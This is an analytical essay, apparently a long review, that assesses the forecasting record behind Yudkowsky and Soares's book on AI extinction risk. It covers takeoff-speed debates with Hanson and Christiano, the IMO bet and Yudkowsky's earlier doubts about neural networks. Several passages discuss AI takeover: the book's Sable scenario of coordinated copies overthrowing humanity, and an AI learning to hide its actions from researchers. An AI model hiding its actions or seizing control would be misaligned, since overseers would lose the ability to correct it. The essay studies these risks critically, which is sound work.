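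The first reply is that Yudkowsky was young. Garfinkel conceded that it might be unfair to bring up something written at 20, and one commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to a dumb high-school essay. Garfinkel did not accept the comparison, because very few students found an organisation and spend years working on a threat they have identified. He seems right. Youth is a decent excuse for a bad guess, but the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles the present one about AI, and in both cases Yudkowsky had thought about the technology for years.

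A better defence is that Yudkowsky disowned his early writing long before anyone used it against the book. Garfinkel objects that nobody knows when Yudkowsky gave up the nanotechnology forecast in particular.

Garfinkel left out some of Yudkowsky's successes. A fellow researcher complained in the comments that most people with clean records have never made any big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". The commenter pointed to how far the effective altruism community had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, but also saw a good case that he tends to be overconfident. Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker doesn't necessarily have unusually reliable probabilities. The reliability of the probabilities matters more for this book because it states its thesis so flatly.

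Yudkowsky and Soares say that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl. The Guardian's reviewer replied in September 2025 that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, and listed the 2010 claim alongside Malthus's population apocalypse and the Y2K bug. The reviewer is fair to the authors overall, conceding that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The review also cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median probability for outcomes as bad as human extinction was 5%, or 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot. Yudkowsky's own figure is above 99%, which the reviewer suggests could come from monomania or from unusually thorough thought.

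### What stands in for the other ice cubes

The distinction between easy and hard calls is sound for ice cubes because everyone has seen ice melt, and for lottery tickets because the odds are known. A lottery in which players pick six numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, and the drawing machine makes each equally likely. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't rely on experience and need something like the lottery's known odds.

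In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of the supplement, the authors argue that a superintelligence could steer the future in many different directions and that "most directions aren't good". This argument assumes that each direction is about equally likely. But engineers train an AI to make some results likelier than others, so counting the bad directions settles little unless training has only weak control over where the AI ends up steering. The authors say that current methods do give people very little ability to choose. They may well be right, but experts dispute this claim about machine learning, and the argument depends almost entirely on it.

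In Lawfare, Kraus lists three questions that the authors have not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A call that depends on all three does not seem easy. The authors say on page 9 that seeing that the call is easy takes "enough background knowledge and careful reasoning". But nobody needs careful reasoning to know what happens to the ice cube, and a reader without the background knowledge has only the authors' word that the prediction about AI is the same kind of case.

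Sceptics have their own reference class, the many predicted technological apocalypses that never happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) examines why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation, and suggests that these predictions follow a common pattern, whatever their individual merits. This record should make anyone a bit more suspicious of the next prediction, but it is a badly biased way to estimate the risk, because nobody would be left to add a correct forecast of human extinction to the list. Some of the predictions may also have failed because people heeded them. Quirk says that the people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything were right about the danger and wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die".

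The nanotechnology forecast is a better test, because Yudkowsky made it himself and in 1999 it would have looked like an easy call. He believed that somebody would build the technology because physics allowed it. As in the ice cube argument, he was confident about the outcome but not the path to it. He admitted in *The Plan to Singularity* that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos". In the essay that Garfinkel quotes, he wrote that civilisation would go on changing until it either created superintelligence or wiped itself out, and that "it doesn't matter how long it takes".

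Nothing has refuted his prediction of where nanotechnology would lead, and perhaps military nanotechnology really would be a disaster. But the example shows how easily this form of argument leads to certainty. Yudkowsky applied it to a technology he thought was about ten years away, and he reorganised his life around the answer. At 17 or so, he had also been sure that superintelligences would be ethical and that he would therefore survive the Singularity. By 1998 he found that belief "suspiciously malleable" to his own desires. The book now treats the same question as easy and gives the opposite answer.

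The authors could correctly reply that their argument today is far more detailed than anything Yudkowsky wrote in the 1990s, but that detail still has to persuade people. Calling the conclusion an easy call adds only confidence. Quirk liked the distinction in general but thought the comparison with physics hinted at the certainty of a natural law.

### Which calls the book counts

Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed twelve such calls. Most are about the future, such as the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. One is Yudkowsky's own successful 2006 prediction about protein folding, and only one is a failure. When the flight attendant Vesna Vulović's plane broke up in the air in 1972, anyone would have said she would die, but she lived. The authors cite her case in the last chapter as a reason for hope, because even easy calls can fail.

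The only personal forecast on Quirk's list came true, and the only miss isn't attributed to anyone in particular. A phrase search can miss things, and the authors may discuss their own errors in other words. But sorting predictions into easy and hard calls favors this result, because in hindsight a correct prediction looks easy, while a missed date gets classed as a hard call that nobody could have made. The authors also use other people's missed dates as examples, such as what computer scientists expected in 2015. Yudkowsky's emails about 2008 would have illustrated the point at least as well, and readers would also have learned something about him.

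One of the book's more modest claims still holds. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a reader who cannot judge their argument should be able to tell that predicting everything will be fine is not an easy call. Quirk found this quite persuasive, and it does not depend on the ice cube analogy. It would justify a good deal of caution, though probably not the title's claim that everyone dies.

### Ten more years

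Outside the book, the authors and their colleagues are more willing to discuss timing. Bensinger and colleagues estimated a year or two to about two decades. This is a proper answer to a hard call because it gives a wide range and some indication of which times are more likely.

Soares has since gone further. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports a podcast interview in which Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked him whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. Soares answered that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", and said that he does not save for retirement. The detail in the headline is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people cannot normally contribute to a former employer's 401(k), and he left Google in 2014.

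The answer concerns the same ten years that he and Yudkowsky said on page 9 they could not vouch for. The two statements are compatible, since a person can be unsure whether something will happen and still think it more likely than not. But a reader of the book would not guess that one of its authors puts the odds above even. The difference may come partly from the year of AI progress between the book and the interview, and probably also from the medium, since an author can correct an interview more easily than a printed page.

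The figure also implies a forecast about when superintelligence will arrive. Soares told Thompson that he does not think the disaster is inevitable, so his odds presumably allow for some chance that governments stop it. If the chance of extinction within ten years still exceeds 50%, the chance that somebody builds superintelligence in that time must be at least as high, and it would be higher still without government action. This is a hard call by the book's own definition, and Soares publicly put a number on it. If people are still alive in October 2036, that will count somewhat against him, unless they survived because governments took his advice.

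## What the authors said about the speed of takeoff

Soares's odds for the next decade are about when superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky has argued at least as much about the speed of takeoff. His record on speed is easier to judge than his record on dates, because capable opponents wrote down their own predictions about it.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump in capability, and by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists a second, live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and MIRI's 2013 e-book of the exchange.

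Yudkowsky listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He thought a well-designed mind should need much less data and computing than a human brain, so a small team could create one without much help from the rest of the economy. He expected the AI to become able to improve itself at some point, with each improvement helping it find the next until it neared the limits of its hardware. He thought this would probably happen well before the AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory.

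To see why one might expect an explosion, suppose each improvement leads on average to k further ones. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in total before the process dies out. If k is 1.1, the process keeps growing until something stops it. Steady progress would require k to stay very close to 1, and Yudkowsky thought AI was unlikely to fit through what he called "the soft takeoff keyhole". A commenter on *Hard Takeoff*, his post from the debate, objected that someone who can't predict the growth rate can't say that the explosion might take a day but not six months. The commenter was right, because k doesn't determine how long each round lasts. If k is 1.1 and a round takes a year, improvements arrive only 2.6 times as fast after a decade.

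Yudkowsky made a separate argument about duration in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. He considered this a narrow range compared with all the durations physics allows, so any intelligence explosion should take "less than a week or more than a century". He admitted that this was a fairly naive version of the argument. He called it an "antiprediction", meaning a claim that sounds startling but assumes almost nothing. His example was telling someone that their lottery ticket won't win.

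The book uses the same example to explain easy calls, but in 2008 Yudkowsky used it to support a claim about speed, which the book would class as a hard call. His argument fails because people build AI, and they order chips, run experiments and raise money over weeks and years. Human projects nearly always fall within the range he thought too narrow to hit. One commenter repeatedly suggested that progress up to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, and complained that Yudkowsky kept answering a different point, that AI must eventually go faster. In a later note on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel narrowed his criticism to Yudkowsky's confidence, saying it would have been unreasonable at the time to be so sure of a fast takeoff.

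In *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list message, Hanson objected that a self-improving AI would need an enormous advantage in sharing ideas internally to outpace everyone else. He argued that people already share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with each other, yet one person innovates so slowly compared with the whole economy that most innovation comes from ideas people share. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks organisms and industries advance through lots of little things and expects the same of intelligence. He would be interested in examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

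Hanson doubted that there would be a local explosion, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in software architecture and its AI quickly pulls ahead. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes his description of this scenario in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In a comment that is evidently his, Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly exploding and taking over the world below 1%, and added that even a 1% risk is serious. He did expect wild growth eventually, but thought it would start with "ems", computer emulations of human brains, and spread through the whole economy.

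Another commenter got Yudkowsky to make a bet. The commenter sent him $10, and Yudkowsky must pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligence without attention to its friendliness and the world doesn't end. The commenter suggested that a week of survival would settle the bet, since Yudkowsky seemed to think an AI could take over the world in that time.

Yudkowsky has claimed that events fit his view better than Hanson's. His main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind that learned only by playing itself and within days surpassed what people had worked out over centuries. A single laboratory built it with a fairly simple design, which Hanson's view would not suggest. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not foreseen the speed of the original AlphaGo and had lost money betting against it, though he took this to mean that reality was even further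 from Hanson's view than he was. But in March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, a blogger at Econlib (2016) thought Hanson had won the debate.

Hanson was probably wrong that brain uploading would come first. Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has advanced much faster. But today's leading systems don't fit well with Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with a deep insight. Large companies train them on a huge stock of human writing, using tens of thousands of specialised chips. Accumulated culture and a big industry both matter a great deal, much as Hanson predicted.

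### Christiano and continuous progress

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, took over the gradualist side of the argument and left out brain emulations. He thought very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. By the time an AI could overpower humanity, he expected weaker systems to have already made the world richer and stranger.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of takeoff over chat in September 2021, and Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published the transcript. Christiano said that AI would develop like semiconductors, aeroplanes or solar panels, and accused Yudkowsky of expecting it to develop like nuclear weapons. He argued that a new invention usually isn't very useful at first, and becomes an industry with predictable progress as people invest heavily in it. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' first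 aeroplane would illustrate his view as well as nuclear weapons did. He thought that having 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium wouldn't produce even 10% of the impact, because the bacterium either reproduces or it doesn't. He compared GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to a self-driving car that copes with 99% of situations, which makes it "economically almost worthless".

They discussed Go at length, since the facts were available. Go programs had gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Christiano estimated that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. That was sixteen years' progress in five, which put it eleven years ahead of the trend. Some of the gain came from more hardware, and his best guess was that it was about ten years ahead. He accepted that this was a big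 jump, and more than he had first thought. He attributed it to how little anyone had invested in Go, whereas companies were already investing heavily in AI that could do economically important work. He also conceded that if AI research by AI turned out like AlphaZero, it "would happen extremely fast".

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a near-term prediction on which their views would differ. Yudkowsky said that his own story looked like business as usual until the world suddenly began to end, while in Christiano's story growth stayed smooth through the end of the world. Both would extrapolate the same trends for the next few years. Yudkowsky was honest about this, but it meant that little that happened in those years could count against his view, and Christiano was frustrated that Yudkowsky still claimed AlphaGo as a success for it.

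Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including the economy doubling within four years before the world ends and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano didn't expect the $10 trillion spending either, at least until after people had faced the risk from misaligned AI.

Christiano's view of GPT-3 and its successors has held up somewhat better. Language models became valuable without first crossing some final threshold. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, and AI has drawn enormous investment even though no one has built a superintelligence.

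### The Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano did give numerical probabilities for one bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). This is a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six very hard problems over two sessions of four and a half hours, and about 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after inviting him to revise it.

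Yudkowsky's figure was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, since he didn't want to lose only because the official challenge required open-source code. No money was involved.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem under the same conditions. "Hardest" normally meant problem 6, except for certain combinations of subjects. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this outcome.

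In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold level. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit, and that the contest's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI had not entered officially (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025), but tested its model on the same problems. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the model had worked without tools or internet access, in a statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Prediction markets had put a low probability on a gold that year, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Both models failed on problem 6, so Christiano's 4% forecast held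 up.

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the win should double an observer's odds that Yudkowsky is the better guide on such questions. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being the better guide, and someone who had given him 20% should now give him 33%. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.1, the ratio of 92% to 84%.

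Even this is probably too generous, because it assumes that the two forecasts were carefully derived from two theories, and Christiano admitted that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. Yudkowsky also thought a gold probably wouldn't happen. One commenter gave it a 30% chance, and by the same arithmetic the result favours the commenter over Yudkowsky by almost as much as it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano.

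The bet is a doubtful test of takeoff speed. Christiano wrote beforehand that it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in AI that proves theorems. Yet he also said that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than slow, smooth scaling.

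The way the gold came about supports this reasoning less than he might have expected. In 2024 Google's specialised systems had already reached silver level with 28 points, though they took two to three days. A year later a more general model scored seven points more, the value of one problem, within the time allowed. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the main advance was in reliability. The sixth was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The wager mostly shows that AI became good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected. It did not cover takeoff, which is about what happens after AI reaches human level in general.

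### From village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky mentioned this win in 2025, but he also made a more important concession about a chart of intelligence he had drawn for years. In the chart, a mouse, a chimp, the "village idiot" and Einstein all sit close together at the left, and the line runs a long way to the right. People who saw it concluded that an AI would pass from the dullest human to the cleverest almost at once.

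The essay behind the chart, *My Childhood Role Model*, makes a different claim. *[SEQ RERUN] My Childhood Role Model* dates it to 23 May 2008. Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain design, with the same parts and perhaps some minor genetic "engine tweaks", and that the distance between them is tiny compared with the distance from either to a chimp. He gave no timescale. His main purpose was to show how much room there is above Einstein, and nothing that has happened since contradicts that.

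Yudkowsky could therefore have used the text to defend himself against critics, but he didn't insist on it. When someone on social media said the tiny gap was completely wrong, he agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", partly out of youthful idealism. He later confirmed that by "distance" he meant the time AI would take to go from seeming stupid to seeming brilliant. In his defence, he said that this had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's 2024 models.

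Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years. That looks steep on a chart of the whole history of AI, but it is a slow takeoff by the usual definition and much slower than the takeoffs people discussed in the older debates. Alexander once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. A former MIRI employee recalls understanding Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The former employee thinks many of the predictions MIRI's circle made at the time only made sense on that assumption.

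A reasonable defence of the old view is that present systems may make up for mediocre reasoning with their enormous knowledge, so their slow climb through the human range may be poor evidence about an AI that learns as efficiently as a person does. On this account, takeoff has not started yet. That may be true, but the people who held the old view did not predict several years of AI that could pass for a dull human and then for a bright one.

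### Takeoff in the book

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say an intelligence explosion is one way the path to disaster could be shorter, because AI may become good enough to help build smarter AI before humans could build a superintelligence by themselves. They don't know how capable the AI that starts this process has to be. It might have to be smarter than a human, or many duller AIs might be enough if they ran for a long time. They compare the process to humanity's own rise, in which people walked on the Moon before any other species had mastered fire. The comparison repeats the 2008 argument from chimps and humans, but the passage gives no timetable.

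The story in chapters 7 to 9 depends on Sable suddenly getting ahead of other AIs, which it does because its many copies learn to act as one. No rival is strong enough to get in its way. For the takeover, the authors need one AI to become much more dangerous than anything before it while nobody organises a response. The takeover doesn't depend on a runaway loop, because the explosive phase of AI research comes late in the story, after humans have lost control.

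In chapters 10 and 11, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". They rely on a weaker version of Yudkowsky's old view of takeoff, in which the first superintelligence differs so much from earlier systems that success with those systems is a poor guide to success with it. They do not claim that events have proved him right about takeoff.

Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, thinks this version needs a defence that the authors never give. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she calls fast takeoff central to their belief that extinction is nearly inevitable, and reports that the concept gets "two sentences in the introduction". If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, each generation resembles the one before, so researchers can learn from it and humanity gets more than one try. Most people working on AI safety hold some version of this view.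 Even *AI 2027*, a scenario with quite extreme timelines, predicts that several competing AIs will grow more capable and more power-seeking over a period of years. Collier also cites the village idiot as a failed prediction about time, which is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's later account of it but not of the original essay.

Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. Collier printed this and disagreed.

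### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky had made this reply before 2025. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written at the height of his debate with Hanson, he said that an explosion taking two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". By 2016 he was describing the claim as the possibility of rapid gains, large differences in capability, or some mixture of the two. How long a gap took to open matters less if the gap becomes large enough.

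Hanson immediately noticed that two years is a long time for nobody to intervene. He commented that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. The reply was that they were discussing a local explosion, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. A slower takeoff thus fit Yudkowsky's argument only if it was also secret, or if everybody else failed to act for some other reason. The book gives such a reason: its authors think companies and governments will see warnings and carry on. That is plausible, but as a claim about politics it is much less certain than the prediction that an ice cube will melt.

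In a 2022 post, Soares discussed recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI rewrites itself to become smarter. He wrote that the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently smart AI "will rapidly improve to heights that leave humans in the dust", not the mechanism by which it would do so. When Christiano pressed him, Soares said that his view did not depend on self-improvement and that it might not matter until after the most dangerous period. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had once confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, and added, "Oops, sorry."

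Soares conceded that the case doesn't need an AI that rewrites itself, an idea at the center of the 2008 debate. This supports part of Yudkowsky's reply. But Soares still used the word "rapidly" and still argued that there are thresholds. He pointed to human evolution, in which natural selection gradually changed primate brains until some crossed a threshold, and then a different process took humans to the Moon. He expects that AI could cross a similar threshold. He also argued that whatever lets an AI do one science well will probably let it do the others.

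Christiano answered that the years since 2008 had looked less and less like this. He said AI that writes code was improving at about the same rate as AI that does other things, and was learning to program in much the way people do. He thought k would pass 1 well before takeoff without anything dramatic happening, because AI would still be slow compared with human researchers. He offered to make forecasts for the next five years in any area where Soares disagreed. Soares said he found it easier to predict the results of particular experiments, and the exchange did not lead to a second bet.

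Even in a slow takeoff, there must be a first AI that could win if it tried, and nobody can safely test that situation in advance. Yudkowsky has made this point while granting that progress is continuous in a formal sense. He wrote that before an AI that can hide its actions completely, there will be one that can hide 95% of them, "albeit perhaps only 2 hours earlier". The earlier system is no help if the gap is two hours, but with two years researchers could catch it hiding things, study how it does so and perhaps fix it, although the fix might still fail on the next AI.

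The danger therefore doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Christiano, the leading gradualist, said in 2021 that his reasons for worrying about alignment were almost entirely separate from takeoff speed. But to show that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, rather than that it could, Yudkowsky and Soares need the lessons from weaker systems to be nearly useless. Some kind of jump is the most natural reason they would be, so Collier is right that the book needed to argue for one.

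### AI research by AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano differ most clearly about what happens when AI starts doing AI research. Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on the research until it crossed a threshold and then an enormous effect, while Christiano predicted that AI would speed up the research slightly before it sped it up radically. In the 2021 transcript from Christiano and colleagues, he suggested measuring how well AI can make further AI progress without human help. He expected steady improvement on any such measure and asked why a self-contained group of AIs would make almost no progress and then suddenly a great deal.

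Yudkowsky doubted that such measures would show what matters. He asked how anyone would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the numbers would capture the change in quality that many people felt. He compared Christiano's questions to asking what effect Homo erectus was having on global warming. In his view, steady results so far are weak evidence about what happens past the threshold, so they could favour Christiano's view without refuting his own. Christiano's view is easier to test, because he said he would find it very surprising if AI research by AI went from much slower than human research to an explosion in under a year.

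## Neural networks: the earlier doubts and the book's account

The AI systems that Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about in 2021 were neural networks. In 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Hanson, he had a low opinion of neural networks and wanted to build an AI that its designers understood in detail. The book's second chapter depends on the fact that the designers of modern AI do not understand it in detail.

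Critics call this a large mistake that he has never properly explained, while defenders think it was a small one that he has admitted. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because he could have held any of three views. He might have thought that neural networks would never produce general intelligence, that they would not do so soon, or that they would be dangerous if they did, and only the first two would count against him.

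### The essays of 2008

In an essay that MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* dates to 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky complained about how people sold neural networks. Strangers who heard that he worked in AI would ask whether he built neural networks or expert systems (programs made of hand-written rules), as if nothing else existed. Enthusiasts argued that logical AI had failed for decades, so neural networks must be the answer. Yudkowsky replied that the failure of one method doesn't show which other method will work. He added that neural networks had also been "failing" for thirty years, but he drew no conclusion from that.

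The essay's short history begins with the perceptron of 1957, which multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and output yes if the total passed a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that it could not learn to output yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Since it must output no when both are off, the threshold has to be zero or higher. Each weight must then exceed the threshold, so their sum does too, and the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on. Networks with more layers can solve the problem, but researchers did not find backpropagation, the method engineers still use to train networks, until 1974. It uses calculus to work out which way to nudge each weight.

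Yudkowsky knew the method and wrote that it worked well on many real problems. He was much harsher about old-fashioned logical AI, which he expected to fall short of general intelligence even on "a computer the size of the moon". He wrote nothing so final about neural networks, and considered them easier to analyse than logic programs because more of the real work happens on the chip, "where I can actually look at it". He also admired a robot that learned to run in about a minute using a network of some twenty neurons. Its builders had based the network on detailed study of biology, given each neuron its own equation, and knew how it worked.

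Someone at a conference told Yudkowsky about a distant forerunner of today's language models. Google had built an Arabic translator from an enormous body of text, although nobody on the team spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky thought this was no more significant than the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue being poor at chess, since as far as he knew the algorithms were well understood. In the book, however, he and Soares say that engineers understand the training algorithm but not what it produces.

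The next day, in *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky attacked the idea that a network should think because a brain does. He wrote that the usual artificial network resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and asked why people compared it to a human's brain rather than an earthworm's. He argued that inventors who copied the flapping of birds failed to fly, while the Wright brothers could calculate that their plane would fly without mentioning birds. He also made fun of anyone who counts the brain's operations, arrives at 10^17 a second, and expects intelligence to emerge from a computer of that speed. At 17, he had used the same figure to predict the date of the Singularity.

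The logic of that essay is fine, and its commenters mostly objected that analogies are still a good source of guesses. But someone who believed the crude analogy in 2008, and expected large networks on fast computers to become intelligent, would have made better forecasts than someone who took Yudkowsky's advice.

*[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* dates a third essay to 7 December 2008. An enthusiast had told Yudkowsky that neural networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody knew how. He answered that if you don't know how your AI works, "that is not good. It is bad". He then listed ways people hoped to get an AI without understanding intelligence, including running the most advanced neural network algorithms on powerful computers. He accepted that duplicating a human brain or rerunning natural selection would work with enough resources, but he doubted the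 rest. He wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you understand about flight is that "somehow birds magically fly".

When LessWrong reran the essay, a reader correctly objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. A later critic found a better example from aviation. The Montgolfier brothers' balloon flew even though they believed that smoke, rather than heat, lifted it.

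A decent defence of Yudkowsky is that he had allowed that natural selection could work, and neural networks are made in a rather similar way. No human writes the program inside one. An automatic search finds it, using a huge amount of data and computing power. Still, in 2008 he listed "advanced neural network algorithms on powerful computers" among the ways that people fool themselves, and that phrase fairly describes how OpenAI made GPT-4.

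### An early warning about opaque AI

Yudkowsky stated his safety objection most clearly in a book chapter on global risk, also published in 2008. He wrote that neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent, and that the people who invented them had not been thinking about long-term safety. His "nightmare scenario" was that the world would end up with a catalogue of mature, powerful and publicly available techniques that combine into an unfriendly AI, but that nobody could use to build a friendly one "without redoing the last three decades of AI work from scratch".

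This is close to what the authors now say has happened. It is a better prediction than most of the ones Yudkowsky is known for, and it was in print four years before AlexNet. He did not give it a probability, and he was equally worried about evolutionary programming, which has mattered much less. The prediction is also hard to square with his remark in the November essay about being able to look at a network on the chip, though there he was comparing networks with logic programs, in which he thought the human typing in the statements did most of the thinking.

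### From AlphaGo to GPT-4

There is less on record for the following decade. Yudkowsky lost money betting against AlphaGo, so its success in 2016 evidently surprised him. But this is weak evidence of his view of neural networks in general, because a program can be extremely good at Go without being a step towards general intelligence.

Bouchard (2023), in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, recalled a Facebook discussion from some time between 2014 and 2017 in which Yudkowsky had supposedly said that deep learning was not the royal road to AGI. Bouchard also recalled, less clearly, that Yudkowsky had leaned towards symbolic, logic-based AI. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, Bouchard stated without hedging that Yudkowsky had considered symbolic AI the more likely route. One reader replied that this seemed to be made up and quoted the line about a computer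 the size of the moon. Another asked to see the original post.

In January 2026, after finding the old Facebook comments, Bouchard added a notice saying that important details were wrong and that readers should treat the recollections as unreliable. The story is therefore no longer fit to be cited against Yudkowsky. It always fitted badly with what he published in 2008, and it grew more definite with each telling, as stories about private conversations tend to.

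In 2023, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say "just stacking more layers of transformers" would not get all the way to AGI. (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all language models.) He said that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected "this paradigm" to go, and that people should notice when this happens and say "oops". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes.

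He was admitting that he had misjudged how far one kind of network would get if people kept making it bigger. He had expected the method to reach a limit, so his mistake was about more than timing. But he did not concede that neural networks are enough, because he did not say that adding more layers would achieve everything that remained. In a TED talk the same year, he guessed that AI companies would produce something smarter than humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". By then he clearly thought that superintelligence could come from deep learning, perhaps without another big idea.

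Neither statement answers Bouchard's question about when and why he changed his mind. Based on a remark by someone who had worked at MIRI, one person who replied guessed that AlphaGo had changed his mind.

### How wrong was he?

Gwern Branwen, a writer who followed deep learning closely and argued early that networks would keep improving with size, gives the friendlier account of Yudkowsky's doubts. Branwen says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, but mainly objected that they were inscrutable black boxes that would be insanely difficult to make safe enough to trust with great power. Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, but so did Branwen and practically everyone else on LessWrong who looked into the subject.

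Branwen also thinks that people forget how unimpressive neural networks were in 2008. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who tirelessly hyped his lab's work, had little better to show than a win in a handwritten digit contest. Branwen allows one exception, DeepMind's Shane Legg, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, partly because he mistakenly believed that neuroscience would supply the design.

Jacob Cannell, who expected neural networks to succeed, is less forgiving. Cannell regards the dislike of them at MIRI and on LessWrong as groupthink and a strong sign of other faulty beliefs. Cannell thinks that saying Yudkowsky merely expected other methods to be safer is a weak defense "if no other paradigms ever had a chance". In Cannell's view, the brain had always shown that a large neural network could work, so the only question was how easily people could build something like it.

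Cannell's own view changed sometime between 2010 and 2014. Training moves a network downhill, towards less error, and people used to worry that it would get stuck in a shallow dip far above the bottom. Cannell realised that this hardly matters when a network has many more weights than it needs. Someone following the field could therefore have realised this several years before AlphaGo.

Branwen is right about "never", which Yudkowsky did not write in any of the 2008 essays. "Not soon" is harder to settle, because he gave no date for neural networks there either. One critic on LessWrong collected his remarks, including a comment under the November essay that he was "no fan of neurons", and asked whether someone who expected networks to succeed would have written them. Such a person fairly obviously would not have. Together with the 2023 interview, the remarks show that Yudkowsky expected AGI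 to come from a different approach.

Some defenders suggest that if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of neural networks, he would have kept quiet to avoid encouraging anyone. This is possible but unconvincing, because keeping quiet didn't require him to write essays mocking people who admired neural networks. The same critic noted that a forecaster with a dangerous secret can publish a hash, a string of characters that reveals nothing at the time but can later prove what the forecast was. A private prediction made without that proof earns no credit, even if it was correct.

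Cannell's complaint is more important for a reader of the book. Yudkowsky's warning about opacity was good advice about which kind of AI people should build, but he also needed to know which kind was possible, and he was wrong about that for a long time. The error influenced what MIRI worked on as well as his essays.

### "Grown, not crafted"

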